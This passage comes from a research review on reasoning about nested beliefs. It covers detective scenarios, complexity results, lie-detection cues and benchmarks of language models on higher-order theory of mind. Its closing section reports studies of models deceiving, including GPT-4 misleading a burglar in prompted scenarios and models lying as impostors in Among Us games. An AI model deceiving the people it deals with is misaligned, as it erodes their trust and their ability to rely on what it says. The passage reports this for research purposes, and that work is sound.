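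Nesting also makes each sample less useful. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) gives the rate at which the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the right answer) falls as the total number of samples, *T*, grows. With *D* layers nested inside the outermost one, the error shrinks in proportion to

1 / *T*<sup>2/(*D* + 2)</sup>

if the samples are divided between the layers in the best way, and in proportion to

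1 / *T*<sup>1/(*D* + 1)</sup>

if every layer gets the same number. The best division gives the outermost layer many more samples than the others, roughly the square of the number in each inner layer. The table shows how many times more samples it takes to cut the error to a tenth.

| Layers inside the outermost one | Best division | Equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 32 | 100 |
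| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 316 | 10,000 |

The figures for the best division apply only when the outer estimate changes smoothly with the inner one. If thieves switch abruptly from one route to another, the mathematics guarantees only the slower rate.

Simulating more suspects can't make up for simulating each suspect's reasoning crudely. Suppose a thief will take a detour if a naive detective would probably accuse them on the direct route, and the true chance of an accusation is 70%. Every thief should then take the detour. But if the sophisticated detective imagines each thief basing the decision on a single imagined verdict from the naive detective, only 70% of the imagined thieves will take it. If each thief goes by the majority of three verdicts, 78% will, and with nine verdicts 90% will. Imagining thousands more thieves makes the estimates of these percentages more precise but doesn't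 bring them to 100%.

### When the detective can reuse an answer

In the snack study, a naive detective's verdict depends only on the floor plan and the position of the crumbs, which makes it easy to store. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) uses the same idea for games in which both players can see the whole situation. It solves the problem for the simplest players first, then uses their stored strategies to solve the next level up. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of levels. For a player ten levels above the simplest, who thinks the opponent could be at any lower level, this means solving 20 problems. Someone who started from the top and stored nothing would solve 1,024, because they would have to solve the simpler problems repeatedly.

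Private information makes storage much harder. Each player's actions now depend on that player's beliefs, so predicting an opponent requires a strategy for every belief the opponent might hold. Because beliefs are probabilities, there are infinitely many of them. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), which sets out a standard model for such problems, limits the nesting of beliefs about beliefs to a finite depth so that a computer can at least approximate the answer. Hoang and Low explain that this can still require too much computation, because nesting worsens two problems planners already have, the number of possible situations and the number of possible histories.

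A detective investigating a burglary might have ten sources of evidence, such as a camera or a neighbour who heard footsteps, and the burglar might have known about any combination of them. The detective then has 1,024 kinds of burglar to consider, each with a different reason to choose one plan over another. There are more cases if the burglar might have suspected that there was a camera without knowing.

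Hoang and Low's solution is to assume that the opponent sees everything and believes that everyone else does too. They show that, for the simplest players, this assumption does little harm when the players' information is nearly complete. But it is a poor assumption for a detective. A thief who believed that everyone had seen the theft would have no reason to lay a false trail, so the detective would never expect one.

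People may also do better when they can start with the innermost belief and work outward. The group that did best on the garden story answered the questions in this order, starting with what Gran thought, but its members also had other help.

### Is depth what makes the problem hard?

Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, asked whether nesting is what makes reasoning about other minds so demanding. They described the task as a problem for a computer, which is given a starting situation, a series of events, what each person could observe of them, and a statement such as "Ayla thinks that Murat believes in unicorns". It has to decide whether the statement is true after the events.

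This problem has been proved PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The same is true even for statements of depth one about a single person, where the problem is NP-hard, so limiting the depth does not remove the difficulty.

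The problem did become manageable when van de Pol and colleagues limited both the number of events, *u*, and the number of ways each event might have happened, *e*. The number of situations to keep track of grows by a factor of up to

*e*<sup>*u*</sup>.

The Sally-Anne story, a false-belief test much like Maxi's, has one event with two possibilities, in which Anne either moves the marble or leaves it. Ten such events would multiply the situations by up to 1,024, and ten events with three possibilities each by up to 59,049. Limiting only the number of events or only the number of possibilities was not enough to keep the problem manageable. Van de Pol and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes from reasoning about change in general and may have little to do with other minds.

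If so, part of the detective's problem is that nobody saw the walk. Someone crossing a flat can go in up to three new directions at each step, so a 20-step walk could take about 3.5 billion forms, although walls, furniture and the ban on repeating tiles would rule out most of them. The detective faces this problem even if the person walking never thought about crumbs. The thief can choose from the same walks but has to find only one good one.

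These proofs concern the worst cases, which encode difficult logic puzzles and are nothing like ordinary stories. Van de Pol and colleagues also warn that people can find a problem hard for other reasons, such as limited working memory. A computer can easily solve the birthday puzzles at every depth tested, yet students almost never solved the deepest ones. So the proofs show that depth doesn't cause the computational explosion, but not that people find deep nesting easy.

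### Memory, noise, shortcuts or a separate ability

If working memory is the limit, a detective may work out what a naive detective would conclude, lose track of that conclusion while considering the thief, and so accept a false trail as genuine.

Noise would produce a different kind of mistake, in which the detective remembers every layer but may still reach an unreliable verdict. Each simulated person is only a rough guess, and the errors pass from one layer to the next.

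Or people may decide that the simulation isn't worth the effort. The distance from the crumbs to each room is easy to see and usually informative, and a detective who doubts that the flatmates planned anything elaborate has little reason to consider anything else.

The snack study can't settle the matter. The simulated thieves that best matched the detectives' judgments were noisier than those that best matched the suspects' routes, but they also put more weight on avoiding accusation and less on a short walk (0.5, compared with 0.7 for the suspects' routes). Noisy thieves and cunning ones can both leave uninformative crumbs, so the detectives may have simulated the thieves badly, or they may have expected more cunning than the thieves showed.

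In *Watch your metastep*, the philosopher Radu Bogdan argues that children grasp beliefs about beliefs years later than simple beliefs because the two depend on different abilities. The early ability is tied to the child's own viewpoint and current situation, and can't produce nested attributions even when memory and grammar are good enough. Most other accounts assume a single ability that either matures slowly or is held back until memory, grammar or step-by-step reasoning improves.

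This boundary could matter for deception because it falls between the thief's thought, at depth one, and the sophisticated detective's, at depth two. But the match is not exact, because Bogdan describes the early ability as nonpropositional, meaning that it does not represent statements that could be true or false. A thief who wants to frame B has to make the detective believe a particular false statement.

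Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. They compare theory of mind to a small programming language with terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", which a person can combine to any number of levels. Their example is memo, a real programming language for modelling social reasoning that Btesh and colleagues used in their work on impressions. On this view, someone who can think "Ben thinks" can already think "Ann thinks Ben thinks", though the longer thought may take more work. Young children might have a smaller language, such as one that can't express false beliefs.

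Adults showed no special difficulty at depth two on the birthday puzzles. Their accuracy fell by 31 percentage points from depth one to two, 16 from two to three, and 33 from three to four. But this is weak evidence against Bogdan, since adults would have both abilities. The table shows what each explanation predicts for detectives.

| Explanation | Expected mistakes | What should help |
|---|---|---|
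| Working memory | accepting a false trail after losing a layer | written intermediate results |
| Accumulating noise | different answers to the same scene, especially at greater depth | more time, or averaging several answers |
| Cheap cues | consistent answers that are wrong wherever the cue misleads | higher rewards for accuracy |
| Separate ability | a sharp drop between depths one and two | memory aids alone should not remove the drop |

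### Telling the explanations apart

A simple way to tell whether people are running noisy simulations or using a shortcut such as distance would be to show them the same scene twice, mirrored the second time so that they don't recognise it. Their two answers should often differ if their simulations are noisy, but be nearly the same if they are judging by distance.

Experimenters could also do part of the detectives' reasoning for them. One group would see a map of the verdict a naive detective would reach for each tile, so they would not have to work out and remember the inner layer. Another group would see where many real thieves had walked when A or B was the culprit, which removes the nesting and leaves only the comparison between A and B. People who still did badly with this second map would be having trouble working backwards from evidence, whatever the depth. If the map of verdicts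 alone improved performance a lot, the trouble would probably lie in remembering or simulating the inner layer.

Adding suspects would test whether people simulate at all. Going from two flatmates to ten means much more work for a detective who imagines everyone's routes, but little more for one who accuses whoever lives nearest to the crumbs. The best possible accuracy would also change, so the researchers would have to compare people's answers with an ideal detective's for each number of suspects.

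None of these tests compares planners and detectives at the same depth, but the researchers could do this by giving the thief a harder problem. Suppose the hall has a camera, and the thief learns that the detective believes the thief doesn't know about it. The thief can now pose for the camera, and the detective will mistake the pose for honest behaviour. To plan this, the thief must think "the detective thinks I think there is no camera", which has depth two, like the sophisticated detective's thought. If people planned such tricks well but still failed as detectives, neither depth nor a separate ability for nested thoughts could explain the difference.

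### Noticing that something is wrong

Simulations by Alon and colleagues show how a target can notice a deception without working out the plan behind it. In each of twelve rounds, the sender had one unit of money and offered the receiver some number of tenths of it. If the receiver refused, both got nothing.

The receiver knew of only three kinds of sender. One made random offers, one wanted to keep at least a tenth of the money, and one wanted to keep at least half. Rejecting low offers from the two greedy kinds made sense because they would then offer more. The receiver did best to accept any offer from a random sender, since rejecting it achieved nothing.

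A manipulative sender could exploit this by pretending to be random. It opened with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender would have been very unlikely to make, and then offered much less. The receiver never became suspicious, because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the eleven possible offers, so twelve low offers in a row are as probable as any other particular sequence. The manipulative senders kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected them to.

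Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver two checks. One compared the money received so far with the range that each known kind of sender would normally produce. A random sender's offers average half a unit, so twelve should total about 6 units, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A receiver who has collected only 2 units by then has good reason to think the sender isn't random. The other check measured how far a file-compression program could shrink the list of offers. A list that repeats the same low offer shrinks more than a random one usually does.

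If no known kind of sender passed both checks, the receiver refused every later offer. The manipulative sender could foresee this, so it varied its offers and gave more away. At one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

When Alon and colleagues made the checks strict, the receiver often mistook a sender who really was random for a fraud and lost money by refusing harmless offers. They suggest that such oversensitive checks could make people seem paranoid even when they are not overthinking anyone's motives. Some settings also cut the receiver's earnings from one type of manipulative sender by more than half. Because that sender knew exactly how the checks worked, it could keep cheating just within their limits.

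These checks rely on repeated behaviour, but the snack detectives saw only one pile of crumbs from one walk, and a successful false trail looks just like a genuine one.

### One good clue

Simple cues can make people better at detecting lies if they choose the right one. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, report nine studies in which some or all of the judges considered only how detailed or how verifiable a statement was. In the first four studies, other judges could use any clue they liked. In the first three, the judges assessed students' accounts of what they had been doing on campus. Some of the students had just taken part in a mock theft of an exam and were lying about it.

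In the second and third studies, which had 338 participants in total, people who judged honesty directly gave true and false statements almost the same average score, 27 and 25 on a scale from −100 to 100. People who rated only the amount of detail gave true statements an average of 37 and false ones 15. When Verschuere and colleagues classified each statement by its average rating, they were right 65% to 67% of the time using the ratings of detail and 50% to 52% using the direct judgments. Each average combines the ratings of many judges, so a single judge would probably do worse.

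The method also seemed to work in live interviews. Four interviewers scored each account for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They were right about 21 of the 23 truthful people and 14 of the 21 liars, or 79% overall. No interviewers judged without the rule, so the study doesn't show how much the rule helped.

Using more cues made judges less accurate. In the largest direct comparison, with 405 participants, judges who considered only detail were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those who also considered other cues. The choice of cue also matters. In another study, ratings of how much speakers looked away, which many people believe is a sign of lying, barely distinguished liars from truth-tellers.

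Judging honesty by detail saves effort, but it works only if liars don't adjust how much detail they give. Verschuere and colleagues told some participants to lie, and they note that people with more at stake might add details to seem credible. The distance rule in the snack study has the same weakness. It helps identify a thief who walks straight home, but it implicates the wrong person if the thief detours past B's door.

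## Can language models follow beliefs nested several levels deep?

The best language models can answer many questions about beliefs nested four or five levels deep, but mostly when they reason in writing first. When four leading models had to answer without doing so, they got only about one in five such questions right. An earlier report that a model had outdone adults at this depth relied on questions that could usually be answered without following every layer. When models fail, they mainly seem to have trouble tracking who knows about which event and then choosing the event that settles the question.

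### GPT-4 and the sixth-order questions

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) started this debate with *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, although they tested the models in 2023 and early 2024. They wrote seven short stories in the style of the Imposing Memory Task, and models and adults judged whether statements about the characters' thoughts were true or false. GPT-4 judged 88.6% correctly and adults 90.4%. On "sixth-order" statements, which should have depth five if the reader's own thought is not counted, GPT-4 scored 93% and adults 82%.

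GPT-4's lead over the adults at sixth order was not statistically significant. The test had only 14 sixth-order statements, each presented in four ways, for a total of 56. GPT-4 got 52 right and the adults got 46. At fifth order, the adults did significantly better than GPT-4, scoring 98% against 82%.

The adults' scores also don't show how well a typical person would do. About 29,000 people took part, but each judged a single statement, and Street and colleagues used the majority answer of the roughly fifty people who saw each version. GPT-4 was therefore compared with group answers, which hide individual mistakes.

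Neither the adults' scores nor GPT-4's fell steadily with depth. Adults scored 93% at third order, 82% at fourth and 98% at fifth, while GPT-4 dropped to 73% at fourth order and returned to 93% by sixth. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at fifth order, and that GPT-4 may have learned the human pattern from its training text. It seems more likely that the order labels poorly reflected how much nesting each statement required.

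### Counting the events behind a question

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check such labels. Its example is a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where it went, and a reader can give it without tracking each person's beliefs separately.

Now suppose they leave one at a time. All four see the cake go into the fridge, and Dan leaves. Amy, Ben and Carol watch someone move it to the cupboard, and Carol leaves. Amy and Ben put it on the table, and Ben leaves. Amy then puts it in the oven. Each longer chain of thoughts depends on an earlier event.

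| Chain | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | oven | 4 |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | table | 3 |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | cupboard | 2 |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks | fridge | 1 |

For a chain of *k* people, let *s*<sub>*j*</sub> be the latest event that settles the first *j* layers. The effective order, *r*, is the number of different events on this list:

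*r* = |{*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*k*</sub>}| ≤ *k*.

The effective order, *r*, is 1 when everyone watches the last move together and 4 when they leave one by one. A question has full effective order when *r* equals *k*.

You et al. applied this measure to Hi-ToM, a 2023 test whose characters move objects between containers, come and go, and sometimes lie. Only 3 of the 120 deepest questions, which name four people, had an effective order of four, while 89 had an effective order of one or two. In just over half of the cases where a layer added nothing, the extra person had seen the same event as someone already in the chain. In another third, people had left at different times but nobody had moved the object in between. In the rest, the story stated a nested belief outright.

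For 85% of the deepest Hi-ToM questions, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a question with a shorter chain of beliefs. The answer key is also inconsistent. Every question appears in two formats, and the official answers differ between formats for 55 of the 120 deepest questions.

The sixth-order statements in GPT-4's test nest only three or four minds, because Street and colleagues also counted mental states that were merely joined by "and". An analysis by You and colleagues put the average effective order of these statements at 2, and found none above 3 anywhere in the test. They used a language model to make these judgments, so the exact figures are less certain than those for Hi-ToM. Even so, GPT-4's 93% is little evidence of how well it handles depth five.

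Some shortcuts can still work when the effective order is high. In the cake story, naming the last place that all four people knew about together still gives the right answer, as it did in Wilson and colleagues' garden story. The measure used by You and colleagues doesn't show how little thinking a question needs, as they acknowledge.

### A test that needs every layer

To test deeper reasoning, You and colleagues built HopToM from 100 sequences of events, each written as both a narrative and a dialogue. Each version has five questions with full effective order, one at each depth from one to five, and four control questions that allow some kind of shortcut. The stories include secret observation, lies, misunderstandings and late arrivals, so the last place that everyone knew about isn't always the answer.

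The table shows how often four models answered the full-order questions correctly in September 2026. The models answered in their own words under direct prompting, without working through the story first.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
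| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The slight rise at depth five for two of the models may come from the design of the test. The deepest belief always goes back to one of the story's earliest events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right by luck.

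With extended thinking, which lets a model write out long reasoning before it answers, the four models' average scores roughly tripled, to 60.5% at depth four and 57.9% at depth five.

Claude Opus 5.5 also did far better when it could choose from seven options. On the narratives, its accuracy on full-order questions rose from 35% to 89%, while the other three models gained 11 points or less. You et al. suggest that options can supply clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options could include the answers to shorter chains, which are hard to eliminate without following the longer one. Claude Opus 5.5 could evidently work out most of these answers in some conditions, and it isn't clear why it failed to do so when answering in its own words.

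Twenty people also answered questions about three of the stories. They got 7% right at depth four and 12% at depth five, or about 9% across the two depths, which is less than half the models' average. This doesn't show that the models are better, because they had the whole text available as they answered and the people could not reread it. The people got only 58% right even at depth one, so many of them had probably forgotten who was where.

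Three stories is also a very small sample, with only three full-order questions at each depth. People did better at depth three (58%) than at depth two (32%), which suggests that the particular questions greatly affected the scores. With the text in view and other help, Wilson and colleagues' participants reached 45% at depth five. A fair comparison would give people and models the same stories, keep the text available to both, and either let both write notes or make both answer immediately.

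Shortcuts helped people a great deal. At depth four, people got 42% of the control questions right, compared with 7% of the full-order ones. The gap was smaller for GPT-6 Sol, and the other three leading models did poorly on both kinds of question at this depth.

### Answering a shorter question

You and colleagues studied the errors of two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, whose internal workings can be inspected. On full-order questions of depth four, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter chain. In the cake story, a model making this error might answer "cupboard", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is.

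Some of these matches would occur by chance. The multiple-choice version lists six possible answers to each question, plus "I don't know". At depth four, up to three of the five wrong answers can be correct answers for shorter chains, so a wrong answer picked at random would match one up to 60% of the time. Chance could therefore explain Qwen's 50%, but it is a less likely explanation for Gemma's 75%.

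The researchers also hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the words of the question and answer. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question usually disrupted the answer most. When it had given the answer to a shorter chain, hiding the paragraph behind that chain had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's. Hiding the paragraph it should have used made almost no difference in these cases.

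You et al. conclude that the models retrieve evidence for the wrong chain. The experiment shows that the models did not use the evidence they needed. It is weaker evidence of how they came to choose the wrong place, because the paragraph that settles a belief usually also names the place. Hiding that paragraph would make the model less likely to answer with that place, however it had arrived at the answer.

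Answering "cupboard" leaves out Dan, the innermost layer. The students who tried the birthday puzzles seemed to leave out the outermost layer more often. At depth two, the models mostly made the same mistake as the children in the chocolate story, reporting what Ben thinks when asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks.

### Writing down who knows what

HopTrace, a method from You and colleagues, divides the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and writes a record of each event, including who learned about it and who knows that they did. The program then answers the questions. In the cake example, it finds the latest event that Amy knew about, then the latest one that Amy knew Ben knew about, and so on, searching the whole story again for each longer chain.

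It would be easier to find the last event that Carol saw and check what Dan himself believed at that moment, but this can give the wrong answer. If Dan had secretly watched through a window as the cake went into the cupboard, this method would give the cupboard, even though the others think he missed the move and still believes the cake is in the fridge. Average accuracy fell by 40 percentage points when the researchers made the program use this method.

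The next table compares HopTrace with step-by-step prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table covers the full-order questions about the narratives.

| Model and method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, step by step | 94% | 58% | 52% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Sol, HopTrace | 89% | 70% | 67% | 76% | 90% |
| Average of four models, step by step | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
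| Average of four models, HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

With HopTrace, the models did better at depth five than at depth two. Once a program handles the nesting, the remaining mistakes come from the records. When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 questions, accuracy rose from 73% to 100%. Perfect accuracy is unsurprising here because the program follows the same rules that You and colleagues used to define the right answers.

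Without the program, the models had to apply the rules to their own records. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to the full method's accuracy, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29% and 34%. So the two stronger models can follow a chain of five people if someone tells them how to arrange the facts and what to look for. They seem to struggle with direct questions because they have to do all of this at once, without notes. The other two also have trouble applying the rules.

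Qwen3-32B, a still weaker model, was limited by its own records, which often left out who had watched secretly or who the others wrongly thought had been watching. HopTrace raised its accuracy across all the questions only from 25% to 39%, compared with a rise from 33% to 68% for Gemma.

The records have to show who knows about whom. When they listed only the people who knew about each event, average accuracy on the narratives, controls included, fell from about 73% to 49%. Almost half the answers were still correct, so looking for the last event that everyone in the chain knew about probably works for many HopToM questions.

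*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RecToM, which builds Amy's version of the story by removing what she missed, then builds Ben's version from Amy's, and so on. The model then only has to say where the cake is in the last version. With this method, GPT-5.4 answered all 400 of the paper's Hi-ToM questions correctly, compared with 78% when it reasoned step by step.

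Lei and colleagues also found that keeping a written record mattered more than having a program update it. Without an explicit list of the facts after each event, the models' accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 4 to 11 points. Having the model, rather than a program with fixed rules, update the list lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

On HopToM, You and colleagues found that RecToM averaged only 55%, about the same as step-by-step prompting. But their comparison may be unfair to RecToM. When they ran it on Hi-ToM with Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 67.5%, whereas Lei and colleagues had reported 98.5% with the same model. The teams used different selections of questions, and Hi-ToM's conflicting answers could explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that RecToM may not have worked as intended in You and colleagues' tests.

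Nobody has tested whether such records would help people. The students who failed the deepest birthday puzzles had pen and paper, but no one had shown them what to write down.

### How a model stores a belief

Researchers can trace simple beliefs inside some models. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a model simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The researchers then asked the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

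The model seems to tag each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup alongside the coffee. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their tags reappear at the end of the text, where the model matches them with the stored copies to find the tag for the right drink. It then uses that tag to find the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each lookup of this kind a lookback.

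To test this account, they ran the model on a second story, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then took the model's internal state at the end of that story and inserted it into the run on the original story. Inserting it in the last layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Inserting it in somewhat earlier layers changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either one. So in those earlier layers the model was carrying a reference to the first drink and had not yet retrieved the word.

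If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model performs another lookback. It tags that sentence and later uses the tag to add Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs.

Language models may track beliefs partly with mechanisms that aren't specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied stories in which Alice drives away from a food truck before its owner moves it. They found components in the middle layers of a model that respond when her belief is out of date. The same components respond to an out-of-date photograph of the truck, and to a copied list in a computer program that stays the same when the original changes. In stories about beliefs, adding the signal measured on photographs shifted the model's answers as strongly as adding the signal measured on beliefs.

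This kind of signal is enough to track Alice's belief, which is either current or out of date. To answer the question about the cake, a model must also track whose belief is out of date according to whom. Sahin and colleagues have not tested nested beliefs, and the stories Prakash and colleagues used had at most one level of belief.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) provide the best evidence on nesting in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, though they treat it as preliminary. They gave models short texts saying that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. One part of a model's internal state held the colour, and altering it changed the answers about both Anna's belief and reality. Another part determined which of the two the model reported.

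One model used the same store for the colour in a belief about a belief as in a simple belief. But the example question is too easy to show whether the model was nesting beliefs. In it, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A model that ignored Anna would also answer "blue". A separate test with three colours avoids this problem, because what one character believes differs from what the other thinks they believe. On that test, another model used a different switch for the nested belief, which is better evidence that it was doing more than reporting the simple one.

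You et al. studied how Gemma and Qwen combine the names in a question nested three levels deep. Information about each person mostly reached the end of the question directly from that person's name, not through the other names. This would fit a model that gathers all the names and then searches for one matching event, although the researchers caution that it doesn't rule out hidden intermediate steps. If models do work this way when they answer immediately, writing out the steps would help because it replaces one difficult search with several easier ones.

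Language models may represent even a character's simple beliefs unreliably. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models' internal representations of a character's belief changed with irrelevant details of the prompt, while their representations of what was true stayed fairly stable.

### Failures that a hint can undo

Steele and colleagues found that a small model's failure at depth two could disappear when the prompt changed. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, answered only 9% of the questions about Anna and Ben correctly and usually gave the cup's real colour. The version trained to follow instructions answered 94% correctly. The base version reached 99% when the prompt laid out two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. They conclude that the model could combine the two but needed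 a cue. However, the first step already produces the right answer, so the model may only have had to repeat it.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, added examples to the prompt instead. Llama-3.1-8B's score on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 60% when the prompt included up to four related questions with their answers. These questions came from the same group of narratives as the test question. Many Hi-ToM questions have the same answer as a shorter question, so the examples may have revealed some answers.

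On another test, which measured a simpler skill, Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what a character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so its errors were systematic. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting actions to 63%. The receivers in the two-table game had similar trouble using what they knew.

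### Private and shared knowledge

Questions about stories can't show whether a model will use what it knows about others when it has to act. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the researchers behind the GPT-4 study, tested this with a game for two copies of the same model. Each copy has a profession and sees the same four words. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. The players win if they choose the same word without communicating.

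If only the first player knows both professions, that player should choose the word that suits the second player's profession, because the second player can't guess the first's. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time, while most of the other 13 models did so in only 20% to 30% of games. If neither player knows the other's profession, both should choose the unrelated word. Most models failed to do this, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew.

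In their written reasoning, the models often treated private knowledge as if both players had it. They made this mistake even though "my partner doesn't know my job" has a depth of only one. HopTrace makes a model write down this kind of fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be exaggerated, because Rocca and colleagues used the same model to generate the ten scenarios.

Repeated games make the task easier, because a player can learn from what the opponent has already done. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and 184 people played a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different levels. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program and did better than the people. In a second game, where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 and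 the human players earned about the same. The most sophisticated opponent in either game reasoned at level 2, so the results show that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent's level, but not whether it can do so at depths of four or five.

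## Are language models better at deceiving than at detecting deception?

It isn't clear that they are, because the two largest studies disagree. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that the strongest models of the time stood out more at lying than at catching liars. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested newer models in the same game and concluded that they are good at catching liars but bad at lying. Neither study measures the two skills on a common scale, and adding a single liar to the game can change which side usually wins. Models can also lie fluently or vote out a suspicious player without simulating anyone's mind, so their results are weak evidence of how deeply they reason.

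### A burglar who expects a trick

The early evidence covered only deceiving. In July 2023, Hagendorff gave ten models short scenarios with two possible actions (*Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, 2024). In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item, and the model must choose which room to point to. In another, the model can stick a misleading label on one of two boxes. The prompt gives the model a goal that it can reach only by deceiving the other person.

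In the nested version, the model is told that someone has warned the burglar about its plan to trick him. The burglar will go to whichever room the model doesn't point to, so the model should point to the room with the expensive item. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose correctly.

| GPT-4's task | Rooms | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead an unsuspecting person | 98% | 100% |
| Predict where a warned person will look | 95% | 99% |
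| Mislead a warned person | 12% | 62% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 12% suggests that GPT-4 usually told the plain lie, which would send the burglar to the expensive item. GPT-4 could predict what a warned person would do but often failed to use the prediction, much like the receivers in the two-table game. When Hagendorff told it to think step by step, its average across the two nested tasks rose from 37% to 71%. Part of the problem was that models often lost track of which item was where.

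The prompt supplies the depth-two thought "he knows I plan to trick him", and to choose correctly a model needs only "he will do the opposite of what I say". Choosing between two prepared actions is also much easier than planning a deception, as GPT-4o's mostly invalid routes in the snack study showed.

### One game, two ratings

Hidden-role games test both deceiving and detecting deception, because a few players have to lie about which side they are on while the others try to identify them. In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is watching. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

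Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 text-based games with 18 models. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, with models assigned at random. The crewmates won by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors won by killing enough crewmates or surviving for 50 steps.

Each model received a deception rating from its games as an impostor and a detection rating from its games as a crewmate. Both use the Elo system from chess and start at 1,500. The expected chance that an impostor wins is

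*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>C</sub> − *R*<sub>I</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *R*<sub>I</sub> is the impostor's rating and *R*<sub>C</sub> is the crewmates' average rating. An impostor rated 100 points above the crewmates has an expected chance of 64%, and gains about 12 points for winning or loses about 20 for losing.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models, but their detection ratings were about the same as those of smaller models and models without reasoning training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took this as a sign that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detection.

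Their result compares models with one another, and wins alone can't show whether models in general are better at one role. To see why, suppose that the log-odds of an impostor win (a measure that is zero when both sides are equally likely to win) are

*d* − *t* + *g*,

where *d* is the impostors' skill, *t* is the crewmates' skill and *g* is the advantage that the rules give impostors. If every model were a better deceiver by some amount and the rules favoured impostors by that much less, the results would be exactly the same. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso drew their dividing line through the average of each rating, so if some models fall on the deceptive side of it, others have to fall on the other side.

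Team size could explain part of the remaining gap. Each game has two impostors and five crewmates. If a team is as strong as its average member, a model that is better than average by the same amount in both roles will help its side two and a half times as much when it plays an impostor. Detection ratings would then be closer together than deception ratings, even if models differed just as much in their skill at detection. A perceptive crewmate might persuade the others, which would weaken this effect but probably not remove it.

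In another 400 games between two models, Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. This fits the claimed trend, but two models are too few to establish it.

### Winning without fooling anyone

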